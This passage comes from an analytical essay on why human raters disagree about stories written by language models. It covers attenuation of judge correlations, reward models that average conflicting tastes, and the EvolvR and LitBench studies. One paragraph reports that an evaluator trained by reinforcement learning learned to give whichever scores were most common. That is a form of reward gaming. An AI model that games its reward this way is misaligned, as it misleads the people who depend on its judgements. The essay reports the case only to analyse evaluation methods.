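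| Literary experts | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude | *New Yorker* authors | 2.2% |

The human-written texts get stronger down the table, from short film synopses to stories in *The New Yorker*, as the raters change from business students to critics. The pattern may therefore not reflect a steady rise in discernment, since business students might also have preferred the *New Yorker* stories.

In a cleaner comparison, 60 language models and 60 people wrote five-sentence stories from cue words, and experts and non-experts rated the stories for creativity. Non-experts and language models used as raters both rated the models' stories as more creative than the people's. The experts' ratings generally agreed with automatic measures. By those measures, the models wrote in a complex style, but their stories tended to be less novel, surprising and diverse than the average person's.

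Random error can't easily explain why two groups of raters would lean in opposite directions, but the difference could come from either taste or competence. Non-experts may enjoy elaborate prose, which is a legitimate preference, or they may mistake it for originality, which would make their scores less valid as measures of creativity. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, so it would help to have non-experts read several stories with the same plot before rating them again. If they then marked down the repeated plot, inexperience was probably part of the cause.

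People can also agree on cultural and social concepts, so these are not always a matter of taste. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested how well one language model could convey a concept to another by labelling examples. Of 1,270 concepts, 65 seemed likely to stay out of reach even for much more capable models, and these often involved identity or membership of a social group. The researchers found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65. People agreed moderately or highly on 76% of those 37 concepts and poorly on the rest.

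Spangher and colleagues use these figures to argue that the limits lie in the language models, not in the concepts. They don't use them to explain why human raters disagree, and the figures are poorly suited to that because they come from separate studies with different coefficients and materials, and cover only concepts that models handle poorly. One study reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 for trained coders identifying parody in television scenes. Recognizing parody depends on shared cultural knowledge, but people who agree that a scene is a parody may still disagree about whether it is funny.

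### Merging preferences into one reward

In their preprint, Wang and colleagues argue that training needs a reward model, a program like their evaluator that scores the writing model's attempts, because their experts showed moderate agreement about single stories. They write that such a model can "distill these diverse human preferences into a unified optimization signal". The version published in 2026 omits this argument, but the idea is common enough to deserve an answer.

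Training a reward model on human scores works if the disagreement between raters is noise. A model trained on thousands of noisy scores can learn what they have in common, and its output may then be closer to a story's true quality than any one rater's score. Hiring more raters could also reduce noise, but researchers would need a reward model even if raters agreed perfectly, because training produces far more stories than people could read.

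If raters disagree because their tastes differ, training on their combined scores can lead the writing model to produce stories that are nobody's favourite. For example, if two equally large groups of readers score three versions of a story, the version with the highest average score can be one that neither group likes best.

| Ending | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
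| Fully resolved | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Mildly open | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

A reward based on the average favours the mildly open ending, although each group has a version it likes much better. The result also depends on the mix of raters. If group 1 supplies more than 57% of the scores, the ambiguous ending has the highest average, and group 2 gets a story it rates 2. Collecting more scores would make the average more precise, but it still wouldn't match either group's ratings.

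For a story that everyone will read, such as one in a school exam, a compromise that both groups rate 3.7 may be better than a story that one group rates 5 and the other rates 2. But preferring the compromise is a choice about whom the story should please, and moderate agreement between raters doesn't justify it.

The EvolvR evaluator was trained on HANNA's crowd ratings, so the preferences it merges are the crowd's, not those of the four experts, who scored stories only after training. Its training material also included explanations of the human scores, which language models wrote in the voices of five characters, including an academic, an artist and a "Sharp-Tongued Reader". All five had to justify the same scores, and a check discarded any explanation that arrived at a different one, so the training material contained different reasons for a score but no disagreement about the score itself.

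Wang and colleagues chose how to weight the criteria in the reward, and say they based the weights on expert knowledge. Creativity has a weight of 5, coherence and complexity have 3 each, and relevance, surprise and engagement have 1 each. HANNA has no scores for creativity, the criterion with the largest weight. If a story gains a point for creativity but loses a point each for coherence and relevance, its reward rises by one. With equal weights, it would fall by one. Diederich's schools of thought differed over this kind of trade-off, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a school.

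Training an evaluator on human scores can also teach it to give whichever scores are most common. This happened when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one version of the evaluator, rewarding it for scores close to the human ones. Its correlation with HANNA's human scores was 0.18, compared with 0.19 for the untrained model. Noise in the human scores encourages this strategy, because a careful judgement of a story then matches the recorded score less often. The researchers also acknowledge that noise in the evaluator's own scores is one reason it improved the stories only moderately.

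### How noisy raters limit a judge's measured accuracy

The limit that noisy human scores place on automatic metrics also applies to language models used as judges. Suppose a rater's score $x$ is the true score plus an error that has nothing to do with the judge's score. The error adds to the variance of $x$ but not to its covariance with the judge. If $R$ is the reliability of the rater's scores, meaning the share of their variance that comes from true scores, then

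$$r_{\text{judge, rater}} = r_{\text{judge, true}} \times \sqrt{R}$$

Statisticians call this attenuation. If a single rater's reliability is 0.5, even a perfect judge would correlate with that rater at only 0.71, as in the earlier worked example. With the average of four such raters, which has a reliability of 0.8, the correlation would be 0.89.

Dividing by $\sqrt{R}$, as in the noise adjustment for HANNA's metrics, reverses the effect. A judge that correlates at 0.6 with one rater of reliability 0.5 would correlate with the true scores at about 0.85. A fuller formula also divides by the square root of the judge's own reliability. This estimates how well the judge would correlate with the true scores if its random variation were removed, so it is the wrong correction for a judge that people will use as it is.

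Attenuation can make a judge look better on one criterion than another because the human ratings are more reliable on one than the other. The average of three HANNA workers' ratings has a reliability of 0.28 for surprise and 0.56 for complexity, so the highest correlations expected for a judge are 0.53 and 0.75. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 on both criteria would be close to the maximum for surprise but well below it for complexity.

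The correction depends on an accurate estimate of reliability. The EvolvR evaluator correlates at 0.62 with HANNA's human scores. The six reliabilities that HANNA's creators report average 0.40, which implies a ceiling of 0.63, so the evaluator would have almost no room to improve. Wang and colleagues' own agreement figures for the same ratings average 0.55, which would raise the ceiling to 0.74 and put the evaluator's correlation with the true scores at 0.83. Both estimates are uncertain because the evaluator's correlation may pool the six criteria, which could inflate it. The second also relies on agreement figures from an unnamed coefficient.

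The attenuation formula counts everything raters don't share as error. If some of it is taste, a judge could do better by learning a particular reader's taste. If raters' scores correlate at 0.5 with each other's and at 0.9 with their own earlier scores, a judge that predicts only the shared quality can't correlate with a reader above $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71, but one that has also learned that reader's taste could reach $\sqrt{0.9}$, or 0.95. If the repeated scores correlated at only 0.5, learning individual tastes would gain nothing. A small study with repeated scores could therefore show whether personalized judges are worth building.

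The same problem arises when a judge picks the better of two stories. If readers split 60–40 on every pair, a judge that gives everyone the same answer can match individual readers at most 60% of the time.

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit, using readers' votes to decide which story in each pair was better. The votes merge the preferences of many people. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear gap in votes and balanced the pairs so that longer stories didn't win more often. The best reward models picked the higher-voted story in 78% of new pairs, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose language model.

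They then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, used a reward model to find the best and worst, and showed these pairs to 46 online workers. The workers chose the higher-ranked story only 56.4% of the time.

The percentage alone doesn't show whether the reward model transferred poorly from Reddit stories to machine-written ones or the workers were divided about which stories were better. Because 10 to 13 people judged each pair, their individual votes could help tell these apart. If nearly everyone chose the same story and it was often the one the reward model ranked last, the problem was the reward model. If most pairs split the workers almost evenly, a different reward model could hardly have done better.

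### What each use needs

A stable ranking is enough to choose a model, but if tastes differ, the ranking holds only for readers like the raters. A publisher of literary fiction and a company that makes a bedtime-story app could run equally careful studies and rightly choose different models. Each should recruit raters who resemble its own audience, and compare the rankings from different groups of raters before averaging them.

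Training on scores requires raters to agree about single texts. If their disagreement is mostly noise, researchers can collect more scores per story until the average is reliable. If it is mostly taste, they can train an evaluator to predict each reader's or group's scores, or the whole spread of scores. This requires many scores from each reader and a record of who gave them. Someone must still decide how to use the predictions, such as whether to let users choose the kind of story they want or to reject stories that any group strongly dislikes.

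A writer who wants feedback needs readers to agree on the specific criterion being rated. If one reader gives a story a 2 for coherence and most others would give it a 4, the writer could spend a week fixing a plot that most readers would find coherent. This can happen even when readers agree closely on the story's overall quality or its relevance to the prompt.

Feedback can still help a writer when readers disagree. Diederich later turned his research into a scale with eight weighted criteria that add up to one score, and critics have blamed the 1961 study for reducing writing to a formula. Haswell argues that Diederich meant the factors and the scale to give teachers a "common vocabulary" for resolving their differences, rather than a way to give a paper a single number. A writer who learns that readers admired the ideas but disagreed about the style knows more than one who receives only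 the average score, and can decide which of those readers to write for.
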